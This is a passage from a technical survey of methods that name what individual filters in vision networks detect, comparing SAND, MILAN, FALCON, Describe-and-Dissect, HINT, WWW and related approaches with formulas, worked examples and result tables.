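*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) masks the filter's top-activating images with its activation map before passing them to CLIP. In the lamp example, CLIP would receive the lamp and perhaps a piece of wall, but no bed. Unlike a rectangular crop, a mask can follow an irregular region, so it can also remove objects close to the one that matters. CLIP then links what remains to words, as in CLIP-Dissect.

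The vocabulary is also larger, with more than 190,000 nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives that Srinivas and colleagues extracted from COCO's captions and from product descriptions in the Amazon-Berkeley Objects dataset. Entries are up to four words long and cover colours and textures as well as objects, scenes and actions. To describe a ResNet-50, they place each entry in 20 sentence templates, such as "a photo of a small {}" and "a blurry photo of a {}", and combine the results. This should make the match depend less on the wording. Templates for small or blurry things might also suit the fragments that masking leaves, though that is a guess.

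A parameter, $\eta$, controls how the activation map is converted into a mask. Srinivas and colleagues set it to 0.10 and compared the resulting filter names with those from three other values, using 50 filters from the first stage of a ResNet-50 and 50 from the last.

| $\eta$ | Same name, first stage | Same name, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76% | 86% |
| 0.15 | 78% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 88% |

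The names that changed were often close in meaning, such as two phrases for the same object. Early filters are more sensitive because their activation maps are finer, so the shape of the mask changes more. Users therefore don't have to tune $\eta$ carefully, but the result is less informative about masking itself, since all four settings mask the image.

A mask can also show that a filter and a person recognise the same thing by different cues. SAND named one filter in the second stage "checkerboard" and one in the third "spirals". Srinivas and colleagues note that each filter's activation pattern differs from the features people might use to recognise a checkerboard or a spiral.

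They also adapted SAND to a ResNet-50 that classifies chest X-rays. The vocabulary combined labels from X-ray datasets with short radiological descriptions that the language model GPT-3.5 wrote for the 14 diseases in one of those datasets. Some names agreed well with the network's structure. For example, three filters that strongly influence the output for pleural thickening, a thickening of the lining around the lungs, were named "irregular, nodular thickening". Some agreement is expected because much of the vocabulary describes the diseases. There were also clear mismatches, such as a name about abdominal organs in the chest for a filter that strongly influences the output for a collapsed lung.

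### Testing the names on generated pictures

Srinivas and colleagues had people rate SAND's names, but this is slow and expensive, so they also devised an automatic test. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws pictures of the named concept, and the score is the share of those pictures that activate the filter as strongly as its top 0.1% of inputs. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with standard errors. They include MILAN, a model that learned to caption filters from descriptions that people wrote.

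| Method | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Last stage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAND | 0.239 ± 0.040 | 0.158 ± 0.023 | 0.149 ± 0.031 | 0.381 ± 0.043 | 0.232 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.154 ± 0.032 | 0.143 ± 0.025 | 0.102 ± 0.020 | 0.228 ± 0.033 | 0.157 |
| Network Dissection | 0.177 ± 0.028 | 0.110 ± 0.019 | 0.091 ± 0.027 | 0.119 ± 0.029 | 0.124 |
| MILAN | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.080 ± 0.018 | 0.077 ± 0.021 | 0.082 ± 0.026 | 0.096 |

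Only about one unrelated picture in a thousand would reach the top 0.1%, so even MILAN's 0.082 is far above chance. With a cut-off of the top 1%, all the methods scored higher and compared in much the same way, but SAND's lead was smaller.

This test is better at catching names that describe the background than asking people about whole images. Generated pictures of "bedroom" would activate a lamp filter only when they happened to include a lamp, whereas pictures of "lamp" should usually activate it. A name that is too narrow, such as "table lamp" for a filter that responds to all lamps, would still pass.

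In the last stage, SAND leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.153, with a standard error of about 0.054 if the four methods' errors are independent, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. In the first three stages the leads are 0.085, 0.015 and 0.047, each less than twice its standard error. The lead averaged over the stages is about three standard errors, which is again convincing.

It is harder to tell how much of that lead comes from masking. Oikarinen and Weng expected CLIP-Dissect's lack of spatial information to hurt most with low-level patterns, which are typical of early layers, but SAND's largest gain is in the last stage. Vocabulary may be part of the explanation. Lengthening CLIP-Dissect's word list from 3,000 to 20,000 brought its names for the final outputs closer to the right ones, raising average text similarity from 0.42 to 0.53. SAND's list is more than nine times as long as the longer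 of these. Unless both methods chose from the same list, some of SAND's advantage could come from having a better word available.

### Why masking fails in LaViSE and works in SAND

Yang and colleagues gave LaViSE's explainer four inputs, and image masking was the weakest. On the ImageNet networks, raters accepted at most 5% of the first words the explainer produced from masked images. SAND also masks images, but its names did better than those of three methods that don't.

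LaViSE and SAND give the masked image to different models. LaViSE passes it back through the examined network, and the explainer uses the resulting activations. SAND uses the examined network only to produce the activation map, and gives the masked image to CLIP. The missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured in ResNets can therefore damage the input to LaViSE's explainer, but it can't affect SAND in this way. CLIP may have a similar bias. Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer was less affected than a ResNet-50, and CLIP's image encoder can be either type.

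The models that produce the words were also trained differently. LaViSE's explainer had little or no training on the activations of either blanked or whole photographs, and it did badly with both on the ImageNet networks. CLIP was trained on whole photographs, and CLIP-Dissect gets usable names from them. On the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet-50, LaViSE's explainer scored 0.10 with whole photographs and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.695.

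These two scores aren't directly comparable because Yang and colleagues' raters saw the active regions highlighted and would have rejected many names that described the background, while Oikarinen and Weng's evaluators judged whole images and gave half points. Still, the gap is so large that the model used to interpret the image probably matters more than whether the image is masked.

CLIP's training data may also have prepared it for masked images. The internet has many product photographs on plain backgrounds, logos and cut-out figures, and a masked image looks more like these than like a typical ImageNet photograph. This explanation is plausible, but it is conjecture, as is the idea that scoring helps. If blanking slightly raised CLIP's similarity score between every masked image and the word "sticker", the word would fit all the filters in a layer. A correction like the one in SoftWPMI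 would largely cancel this effect, while LaViSE's vote would count it every time.

The way the pixels are removed could also matter. LaViSE's strict 0.5% threshold often leaves only a small patch. SAND's names hardly change as $\eta$ varies between 0.05 and 0.20, so the exact outline seems to have little effect on CLIP's output within that range. Those trials changed how much of the image stayed visible, but not what filled the rest. Balasubramanian and Feizi showed that the fill has a large effect on a ResNet-50's classification accuracy, but its effect on which of 190,000 phrases CLIP selects might be different.

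Experiments support the claim that blanking disturbs convolutional classifiers like those LaViSE examines, but the explanations for CLIP's success are untested. The two sets of results don't strictly conflict, because Yang and colleagues changed only the input and kept the explainer fixed, whereas SAND and CLIP-Dissect are complete methods that may differ in more than the mask. Giving LaViSE's masked photographs to CLIP, with the same 1,208 Visual Genome categories as the word list, would help settle the matter. If the names became good, the problem would lie in the examined network or the explainer. If they stayed poor, the strict threshold and the blank filling would be the likelier causes.

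## MILAN, FALCON and Describe-and-Dissect: describing highlighted or cropped regions

MILAN, which came last in SAND's test on generated pictures, composes its own names instead of choosing them from a long list of phrases as SAND does. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) show a filter that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. MILAN described it as "grass around animals", a concept that few lists would include.

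### A captioning model for active regions

MILAN starts from a filter's 15 top-activating images. In each one, a mask marks where the filter's activation is in its top 1%, a looser threshold than Network Dissection's 0.5%. A captioning model turns the 15 images and masks into one description:

1. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet processes each whole photograph. This network is separate from the one being examined, and its weights stay fixed.
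2. At five depths of the ResNet-101, MILAN resizes the mask to fit the grid, multiplies every activation map by it, and adds up the values that remain in each map.
3. The sums from all five depths form one list of 3,904 numbers per photograph.
4. A decoder writes the description word by word. Before each word, it computes attention weights that set how much each of the 15 photographs contributes.

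For photograph $x_j$ with mask $m_j$, the sum for map $c$ at depth $\ell$ is

$$v_{j,\ell,c} = \sum_p m_j(p)\; g_{\ell,c}(x_j)(p)$$

where $g_{\ell,c}(x_j)(p)$ is the map's value at position $p$. This is activation masking, as in the LaViSE comparison, but applied to a different network.

To train the decoder, Hernandez and colleagues collected a dataset called MILANNOTATIONS, which covers about 20,000 units from seven networks, including image generators and a vision transformer as well as classifiers. Three people looked at the highlighted regions for each unit and summarised everything they saw in one sentence. The decoder therefore trains on the same kind of input that it later describes, unlike LaViSE's explainer.

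### Penalising generic captions

People often describe such regions correctly but vaguely. For one filter that responds to text on screens, a person simply wrote "text". To favour more specific descriptions, MILAN scores each candidate $d$ for the set of regions $E$ by

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability the captioning model assigns to the description, and $p(d)$ is the probability assigned by a language model trained only on the text of the human descriptions. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI is also based on. Hernandez and colleagues found that this setting led to ungrammatical descriptions because the score penalises common words such as "the", so they set $\lambda$ to 0.2.

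With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty on common descriptions is mild. Suppose "text on screens" is 100 times rarer than "text" among human descriptions. The rarer phrase gains a factor of $100^{0.2} \approx 2.5$, so it ranks higher only if "text" is less than 2.5 times as likely as "text on screens" given the regions. With $\lambda = 1$, the factor would be 100. MILAN also considers only 50 candidates, all of which are already likely under the captioning model.

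Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks whose descriptions they had left out of its training. They used BERTScore to measure agreement. It compares two sentences using a language model's vectors for their words, and a higher score means closer agreement.

| Examined network | Network Dissection | MILAN without the penalty | MILAN | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
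| AlexNet, places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The penalty helped in all four networks, though by only 0.01 in the last. MILAN's descriptions matched people's descriptions more closely than people's matched one another's. This doesn't show that MILAN describes filters better than people do, because a vague description can be moderately close to three very different ones.

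*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* offers evidence that a vague label can score well in this kind of test. Bai, Iyer and colleagues compared several methods with the human descriptions of 103 filters in a ResNet-152, choosing filters on which at least two of the three people roughly agreed. When they gave every filter the same label, "depictions", it was closer on average to the human descriptions than the output of MILAN, CLIP-Dissect or their own method, on all three measures of text similarity. Agreement with MILANNOTATIONS is therefore weak evidence that a name is informative. Hernandez and colleagues call their own comparison mainly a sanity check.

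MILAN's descriptions are plainer than the human ones. On the held-out units, they average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and use about 1,000 different words, while people used 4,600.

### A third of the filters called "text"

Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, give the clearest count of MILAN's generic labels. They used GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, to describe 512 filters in the last stage of a CLIP ResNet-50 image encoder from a grid of each filter's top-activating images. MILAN labelled 168 of the same filters "text", a word that appears about 50 times in Hoang and colleagues' descriptions. For many of the 168, they found something more specific, such as a particular word or text from video games.

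Hoang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a more detailed description isn't necessarily more accurate. CLIP also learned from internet images, which contain a lot of writing, so many of its filters may really respond to text. But if 168 filters share one label, we can't use that label to tell them apart, and the penalty on generic captions was meant to prevent this.

A generic label can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and then tested it on photographs with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 filters examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. Choosing filters to delete in the same way but ignoring the descriptions raised it by less than one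 point. So the labels identified filters that made the network rely on the writing, although "text" doesn't specify which writing each filter detects.

MILAN's other mistakes show the limits of its training. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for some filters it described what was around the highlighted regions instead of the regions themselves. Its masking method makes the second mistake possible, because values inside the mask depend partly on pixels outside it.

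### FALCON: removing words that also fit other images

FALCON, which Kalibhat and colleagues published in 2023, takes its words from existing captions. According to *CoSy*, FALCON uses Grad-CAM, an attribution method, to find the important part of each top-activating image, and crops the image to that part. CLIP then compares the crops with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the internet, and FALCON keeps the five best captions. It also collects words for a second set of images that the filter doesn't respond to, and removes any word that fits both sets from the filter's list.

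The second set determines which words are removed from the list. *CoSy* describes this set as the least activating images, while *Contrastive Semantic Projection* and Bai and colleagues describe it as images that resemble the top-activating ones but activate the filter weakly. If a lamp filter's top images are bedrooms, the least activating images might show the sea, and removing "sea" and "waves" from the list would not help. Using bedrooms without lamps as the second set would remove "bedroom" and "pillow".

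However, removing whole words can discard good names. If the filter detects lit lamps, one of the similar bedrooms may contain a lamp that is switched off. "Lamp" then fits both sets and is removed. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani et al.) likewise objects that a word can be partly relevant, and that deleting it may leave a less accurate list.

FALCON also leaves most filters unnamed. According to Bouanani and colleagues, only about 20% met its criteria for being explainable, and many of the filters responded to several concepts that no short description could cover. Hoang and colleagues ran FALCON's published code on the first 100 outputs of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and got names for 11. Each of these outputs stands for one class, so the criteria must also reject units with a clear meaning.

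Even the 11 names varied in accuracy. The output for the harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, got "people, person, harvestman", which includes the right answer. The toucan output got "parrot, yellow, head", and the scorpion output got "swatch, carpet, iii".

To explain more of a network, FALCON describes groups of filters that respond together. For example, if another filter responds to vegetables in general, the images that activate both it and the clock-and-cauliflower filter should mostly show cauliflower, so the pair has a clearer meaning than either filter alone. But a name for the pair doesn't explain what each filter does in other images, and a layer contains far more possible groups than filters. Bouanani and colleagues add that the search for groups depends on settings that are sensitive to the choice of network and dataset.

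### Contrast without deleting words

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* keeps FALCON's contrasting images but applies them to individual filters, and subtracts shared content from CLIP's image vectors instead of deleting words. For each of a filter's 30 top-activating images, the method finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the filter less than average. If $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ are CLIP's vectors for the two images, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

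$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\, \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-) \rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two vectors, which here equals their cosine similarity. With $\gamma = 1$, the method removes the first vector's component along the second. It then sums the corrected vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and chooses the label whose text vector best matches the sum.

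Suppose CLIP's space had just two directions, "lamp" and "bedroom". A bedroom with a lamp has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and a similar bedroom without one has (0, 1). Before subtraction, "bedroom" matches the first image better than "lamp" does. The cosine similarity of the two images is 0.8, so fully subtracting the second image's vector gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0), which leaves only "lamp". With $\gamma = 0.5$, half as much is subtracted and the result is (0.6, 0.4), which "lamp" still matches better than "bedroom" does.

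This calculation doesn't use the position of the filter's response. CLIP receives both images whole, so the method has to separate the lamp from the room by contrasting the two images. This can work only if the dataset contains suitable bedrooms without lamps.

Bouanani and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures of them. The score is the filter's mean activation on those pictures, as a percentage of its highest activation in the probe dataset. These are the results for 200 filters in the last stage of a ResNet-50, all with labels from the same vocabulary:

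| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No contrast ($\gamma = 0$) | 28.2 |
| Subtracting each label's match with the contrasting images | 29.6 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 |
| Projection with $\gamma = 0.5$ | 31.2 |
| Projection with $\gamma = 1$ | 34.4 |

The standard errors are about 1.9, but the methods name the same filters, so differences between them are more reliable than the standard errors suggest. Bouanani and colleagues regard the method in the second row as a softer version of FALCON because it penalises shared labels without deleting them. It gains only 1.4 points, compared with 6.2 for full projection, so most of the benefit depends on how the method uses the contrasting images.

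Bouanani and colleagues also tested a ResNet-101 and two sets of features extracted from CLIP. Across all four feature sets and three vocabularies, projection scored 14% higher in relative terms (about 5.3 points) than SemanticLens, which averages the vectors of the top-activating images, and 6% higher (about 2.4 points) than CLIP-Dissect. They chose the filters with the highest average activation rather than a random sample. A different method did best on another measure, the correlation between activations and how well a label fits, taken over many images.

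Contrast can also help in writing the candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model two grids, one of top-activating images and one of their contrasting partners, and asked what only the first contained. For 200 features of a CLIP model, this produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model saw only the first grid. For the ResNet-50, adding the new labels to the vocabulary raised the projection's score from 34.4 to 39.1 when they were written without contrast, and to 41.2 when they were written with it. Improving the candidates therefore raised the score about as much as improving the method of choosing between them.

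Subtracting too much can produce a wrong label. One feature's top images showed elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full projection removed so much of what animals have in common that the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

The problem was worse with photographs of skin lesions, where the two sets had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full projection leaves a vector only $\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2} = 0.28$ times as long as the original, and much of what it removes may be useful. Full projection had a lower correlation score than no contrast with the basic vocabulary, while partial projection did best of all the methods with labels written using contrast. The best projection strength depends on the data, and Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing it.

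### Describe-and-Dissect: captions for crops and whole images

Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, returns to cropping but keeps the whole images as well. It selects the crops from the activation map by Otsu's method, which finds a threshold for each map separately. For a possible threshold, let $W_f$ and $W_b$ be the shares of values above and below it, and $\mu_f$ and $\mu_b$ their averages. Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximises

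$$W_b\, W_f\, (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

For a map with the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 5 and 6, separating 5 and 6 from the rest gives a between-class variance of 5.3. Including the 1 gives 3.75, and keeping only the 6 gives 2.9, so the region consists of the two highest values. Dividing all eight values by 100 wouldn't change the split. Unlike Network Dissection's threshold, this one therefore finds a region even in an image to which the filter hardly responds. This has a limited effect because Describe-and-Dissect crops only the highest-activating images.

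The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a rectangle around each connected region above the threshold and crop the image to the largest ones, skipping those that overlap too much with earlier crops.
2. Add the crops to the probe dataset, run them through the examined network, and select the images or crops with the highest average activation.
3. Caption each selected picture with BLIP, a model that describes images in words.
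4. Have GPT-3.5 summarise what most of the captions share, in five candidate descriptions.
5. Generate ten pictures of each candidate with Stable Diffusion and run them through the examined network. The best candidate is the one whose pictures activate the filter strongly and also resemble the original top-activating images.

Step 2 checks whether the filter still responds once the surroundings are gone. A crop is selected only if it activates the filter strongly. But if the crop is enlarged to the network's usual input size, the object fills more of the grid, which can raise the average activation by itself.

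The summary in step 4 removes details that belong to a single picture. Without it, a filter for the colour orange got the description "pile of oranges", which fitted just one of its images. Step 5 had a smaller effect. In a test with 50 filters from each stage of a ResNet-50, using generated pictures to choose among the candidate descriptions raised the average human rating from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, though ratings for first-stage filters did not improve.

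Bai and colleagues' main human study used 800 filters from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on images of places. Three workers on Mechanical Turk saw the ten images that most activated each filter and rated four descriptions of it from 1 to 5.

| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |
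| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |

These figures exclude about a quarter of the responses, in which a worker's choice of the best description contradicted the ratings. The lead is large and similar on both networks, so raters clearly preferred these descriptions. But, as in the CLIP-Dissect studies, they judged whole images rather than the part that activated the filter. Bai and colleagues also selected the images by average activation, as CLIP-Dissect does, and acknowledge that using the highest activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

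A fluent description can also be of little use. In a network for classifying satellite images, 42% of the last stage's filters had descriptions involving "fishing". Deleting all of these filters left the accuracy for every class unchanged, so Bai and colleagues conclude that they are irrelevant to the task. Perhaps the filters hardly respond to anything, in which case "fishing" may come from a few images that happened to rank highest for all of them.

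### One lamp, cropped and masked

In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a bedroom with an arched lamp leaning over the bed, a lamp filter might respond in five cells of the 7 by 7 grid that form a diagonal staircase. Each cell covers 1,024 pixels, so a mask that follows the cells keeps 5,120 pixels, about a tenth of the photograph, and fills the rest with a single colour. The smallest rectangle around the staircase covers nine cells, so a crop keeps 9,216 pixels. Of these, 44% lie outside the active region and might show a pillow and part of the headboard.

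The crop is still an ordinary photograph, with enough of the surroundings to make the lamp recognisable. A captioning model might describe it as "a lamp above a pillow". The mask removes the pillow but also the natural pixels around the lamp, so the model may describe the result as a bright shape on a grey background. SAND's results show that CLIP can name masked images well, but CLIP only ranks phrases from a list. An artificial background could worsen a captioning model's output more, because the model generates a description of the whole picture.

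If the pillow appears in only a few of the filter's crops, GPT-3.5 can leave it out of the summary. If lamps appear beside pillows throughout the dataset, GPT-3.5 can't determine which one the filter detects. A tighter mask or a contrasting image, such as a bed without a lamp, could then help.

Cropping also suits Describe-and-Dissect because the examined network has to process the cropped image in step 2. A masked photograph would introduce the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found in ResNets. MILAN avoids both blank areas and rectangular crops by masking activations inside its ResNet-101. In the lamp example, it would ignore most of the pillow's activations, but the lamp's activations would still be influenced by the pillow next to it.

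### How much does the region add?

Bai and colleagues call cropping a critical component of Describe-and-Dissect, because captioning models tend to mention things unrelated to the filter's response. They support this with examples where adding crops improves the description. They give no ratings or counts for this comparison, so readers can't tell how often cropping changes a name or makes it worse.

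Other examples from the same paper favor whole images. For a filter in the first stage of a ResNet-50, the crops suggested only "blue", while whole images suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues consider this an improvement, but "blue" may well be the better name for a filter this early, as it probably was for the one that CLIP-Dissect called "underwater". A filter in the third stage is a more convincing example. Its crops were so small that BLIP described them wrongly, and whole images made it clearer that the crops showed dogs.

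Hernandez and colleagues' ablation of MILAN changes the scoring formula but keeps the mask, so it measures how much specific captions help, not how much knowing the region helps. The LaViSE comparison does measure the benefit of knowing the region, but its explainer did so poorly on whole photographs that the gain could be much smaller for CLIP or BLIP.

Finding the right region also doesn't guarantee an accurate description. One filter in Bai and colleagues' list of failures seems to detect animal ears, but Describe-and-Dissect missed the ears and added that the animals were resting. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* improved its labels without using regions, which suggests that contrast can provide some of the same benefit. FALCON uses both crops and contrasting images, so removing each in turn and rating the names against highlighted regions would show how far one can replace the other.

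## HINT, WWW and SemanticLens: choosing the region by attribution

Crops, image masks and activation masks all use the activation map to find the part of a photograph that a filter responded to. The map gives the filter's exact output at each position, but it is less reliable for identifying which pixels produced that output.

### Why the active cell may not be the cause

A cell's receptive field is the square of pixels that can influence its value. In the last stage of ResNet-18, this square is much larger than the cell's own patch. A filter in the first layer covers 7 by 7 pixels. Each later filter also takes in the neighbouring cells on every side, which lie further apart in the photograph as the grid gets coarser. The receptive field grows to 43 pixels wide by the end of the first stage, 99 after the second, 211 after the third and 435 after the last. The photograph is only 224 pixels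 wide, so even a corner cell can depend on almost all of it.

Pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually affect the cell's activation more, because they reach the cell by many more routes through the layers. The active region often contains at least part of the cause, but it may not. Hernandez and colleagues' filter for grass near animals may be active over the grass while the animal that raises its activation stands a few cells away. A tight crop of the active region would then show only grass.

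One can use attribution to look directly for the cause of a filter's response, but the result depends on which output one starts from. In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish between changing the input to see how a neuron reacts and changing the neuron to see how the prediction reacts. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a bedroom, and one of its filters detects lamps. The lamp's pixels caused the filter's response, but the bed's pixels may have contributed most to the classification. A heat map highlighting the bed would then explain the classification correctly but suggest the wrong name for the filter.

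### HINT: regions that matter for a class

*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) links filters to concepts at several levels of generality. A husky, for example, is also a canine, a carnivore, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, and has ImageNet's 1,000 categories at its lowest level. The networks were not trained on labels such as "mammal", so filters that detect the broader concepts would reflect the networks' own generalisations.

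HINT uses labelled images but needs no annotation masks:

1. Run an image of the concept through the network and calculate how sensitive the class score is to each activation in the chosen layer. Wang and colleagues average this over several copies of the image with random noise added.
2. At each grid position, combine the sensitivities for all the filters into one number, and rescale these numbers to between 0 and 1. Positions that reach 0.5 form the responsible region, and the rest count as background.
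3. Train a linear classifier for the concept. Its input is the list of all the filters' activations at one position. It learns to separate the concept's responsible positions from the background and from those of other concepts.
4. Measure how much each filter contributes to this classifier.

All the filters in the layer share the same region, so it explains the network's decision rather than the response of any one filter. The calculation also stops at the chosen layer, so it can identify which cells mattered for the class but not which pixels in the photograph made those cells active.

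### Shapley values

To measure a filter's contribution, Wang and colleagues prefer Shapley values to the filter's weight in the linear classifier, which would be the simplest measure but treats filters as independent. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the participants. A filter's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when filters are added one at a time, over every possible order.

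Suppose a classifier can use two filters, A and B.

| Filters available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A | 70% |
| B | 50% |
| A and B | 90% |

If A joins first, it adds 20 points and B then adds another 20. If B joins first, it adds nothing and A then adds 40. A's Shapley value is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points, and B's is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10. The two values sum to the whole improvement of 40 points. B gets some credit, although it adds nothing alone, because it adds 20 points when A is already present.

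With 512 filters there are far too many orders to try, so HINT samples random subsets $S_i$ of the other filters. It retrains the classifier with and without filter $d$, randomising the values of all the filters left out, and compares the outputs:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{M\,|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \left| \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Big( L^{\langle S_i \cup d \rangle}(r) - L^{\langle S_i \rangle}(r) \Big) \right|$$

$R$ is the set of grid positions, $M$ is the number of samples, and $L(r)$ is the classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that position $r$ belongs to the concept. Because of the absolute value, a fall in confidence counts as much as a rise. A filter that responded only to lettering could therefore score well for "bird", since lettering is good evidence that a position doesn't show a bird. A high score means the filter is informative about the concept, but the filter may not detect it.

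Lee and colleagues report a more general criticism, that a trained classifier of this kind may pick up a correlation that the examined network doesn't use. HINT's responsible regions come from the network's own class scores, but its Shapley values describe the added classifier.

### What HINT found, and the localisation test

In the last convolutional stage of VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG16, filter 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". To see where such concepts emerge, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for "mammal" at several depths. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.46 in a later layer and about 0.8 at the end.

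Filter 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the classifier for "bird" also responded to the wheels of cars. Perhaps the filter detects a rounded outline, but HINT's hierarchy doesn't include that concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HINT can't handle concepts outside the hierarchy or more specific than ImageNet's categories. This excludes most parts, textures and colours, which many filters detect.

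HINT tests the links between filters and concepts by training classifiers on only the highest-scoring filters and using them to locate objects. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box exceeds 0.5. The concept used is "animal" for a collection of bird photographs and "whole", the top of the hierarchy, for ImageNet. The table compares HINT with the best of ten methods designed to locate objects without training on boxes.

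| Test | Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Best earlier method | 69.3% | 73.7% | 70.7% |
| Birds | HINT, 10% of filters | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| Birds | HINT, 80% of filters | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | Best earlier method | 52.0% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | HINT, 10% of filters | 64.7% | 59.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet | HINT, 80% of filters | 62.6% | 70.7% | 58.7% |

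The earlier methods used networks trained further on the bird photographs, while HINT used networks trained only on ImageNet. But HINT had an easier task, because it only had to find an animal or object of any kind. Published scores in this field often count an image only if the network also names the right class. If the earlier methods were scored this way, the comparison favours HINT.

Wang and colleagues conclude that few filters in VGG-16 are responsible for "animal", because 10% of them did as well as 80%, while most filters in ResNet-50 contribute. The results for 80% of the filters are weak evidence that HINT chose the right ones, since almost any selection of that size would include most of the useful filters. A test with just 20 filters from VGG-19 is more informative. The filters with the highest Shapley values located objects better than those with the largest classifier weights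 or a random selection, but the regions matched the objects poorly, with an IoU of at most about 0.12.

Wang and colleagues also slightly altered photographs of objects other than birds so that VGG-19 classified them as birds. In a photograph of a coffee mug, the classifier for "bird" then highlighted the only pointed shape. They trained a new classifier on such regions from 300 altered photographs. In their longer account, this classifier located real birds with 64.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one trained on real birds. This suggests that at least some of what the network uses to recognise birds also occurs in other objects, and that "pointed shape" might be a better name for some of the filters involved.

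### WWW: names from whole images, explanations from contributions

Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, set out to explain what a filter detects, where in a photograph it responds and why the network made its prediction. The naming step takes a filter's 40 top-activating images and uses CLIP to compare them with every word on a list. The score of word $j$ is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{o=1}^{n} \Big[ \cos(v_o, t_j) - \cos(v_o, t_{\text{tem}}) \Big]$$

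where $v_o$ is CLIP's vector for image $o$, $t_j$ is its vector for the word in a phrase such as "a photo of a lamp", and $t_{\text{tem}}$ is its vector for the phrase with the word left out. WWW keeps every word whose score exceeds 95% of the highest.

Subtracting the similarity to the empty phrase raised the F1 score from 0.336 to 0.420 in Ahn and colleagues' tests. They suggest that the subtraction makes concepts easier to tell apart. But the subtracted term is the same for every word, so it changes only how many words pass the cut-off, not their order.

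For example, suppose a filter's images have an average similarity of 0.30 to "lamp", 0.29 to "lampshade" and 0.20 to the empty phrase. Without subtracting the empty phrase's similarity, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and both words pass. With the subtraction, the scores are 0.10 and 0.09 and the cut-off is 0.095, so only "lamp" passes. The subtraction makes the list shorter and more precise, but "lamp" is the best word either way.

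These names come from whole photographs, so attribution plays no part in them. WWW also produces a list of "minor concepts" by repeating the procedure with 40 top-activating crops and a looser cut-off of 90%. It uses attribution only afterwards, to explain a particular prediction. The contribution of filter $u$ to the class score $f$ is

$$w_u = \big| f(x) - f(x;\, a_u \leftarrow 0) \big| \approx \left| a_u \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_u} \right|$$

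The first expression is the change in the class score when the filter's activation $a_u$ becomes zero, and the second estimates that change from the gradient. Ahn and colleagues describe this as an approximation to the Shapley value. In the two-filter example, removing A from the pair lowers the score by 40 points and removing B lowers it by 20, while their Shapley values are 30 and 10. Removal measures only what each filter adds when all the others are already present, so it can count a joint effect twice.

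The difference disappears in the last convolutional stage of a ResNet, which supplies most of Ahn and colleagues' examples. There, the class score before conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of the filters' average activations, so each filter adds the same amount regardless of order. Taking the absolute value again hides whether a filter raises or lowers the score, so a filter that strongly lowers it can rank as important for the class.

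WWW then multiplies each important filter's activation map $A_u$ by its contribution and adds up the results:

$$M(x) = \sum_u w_u\, A_u(x)$$

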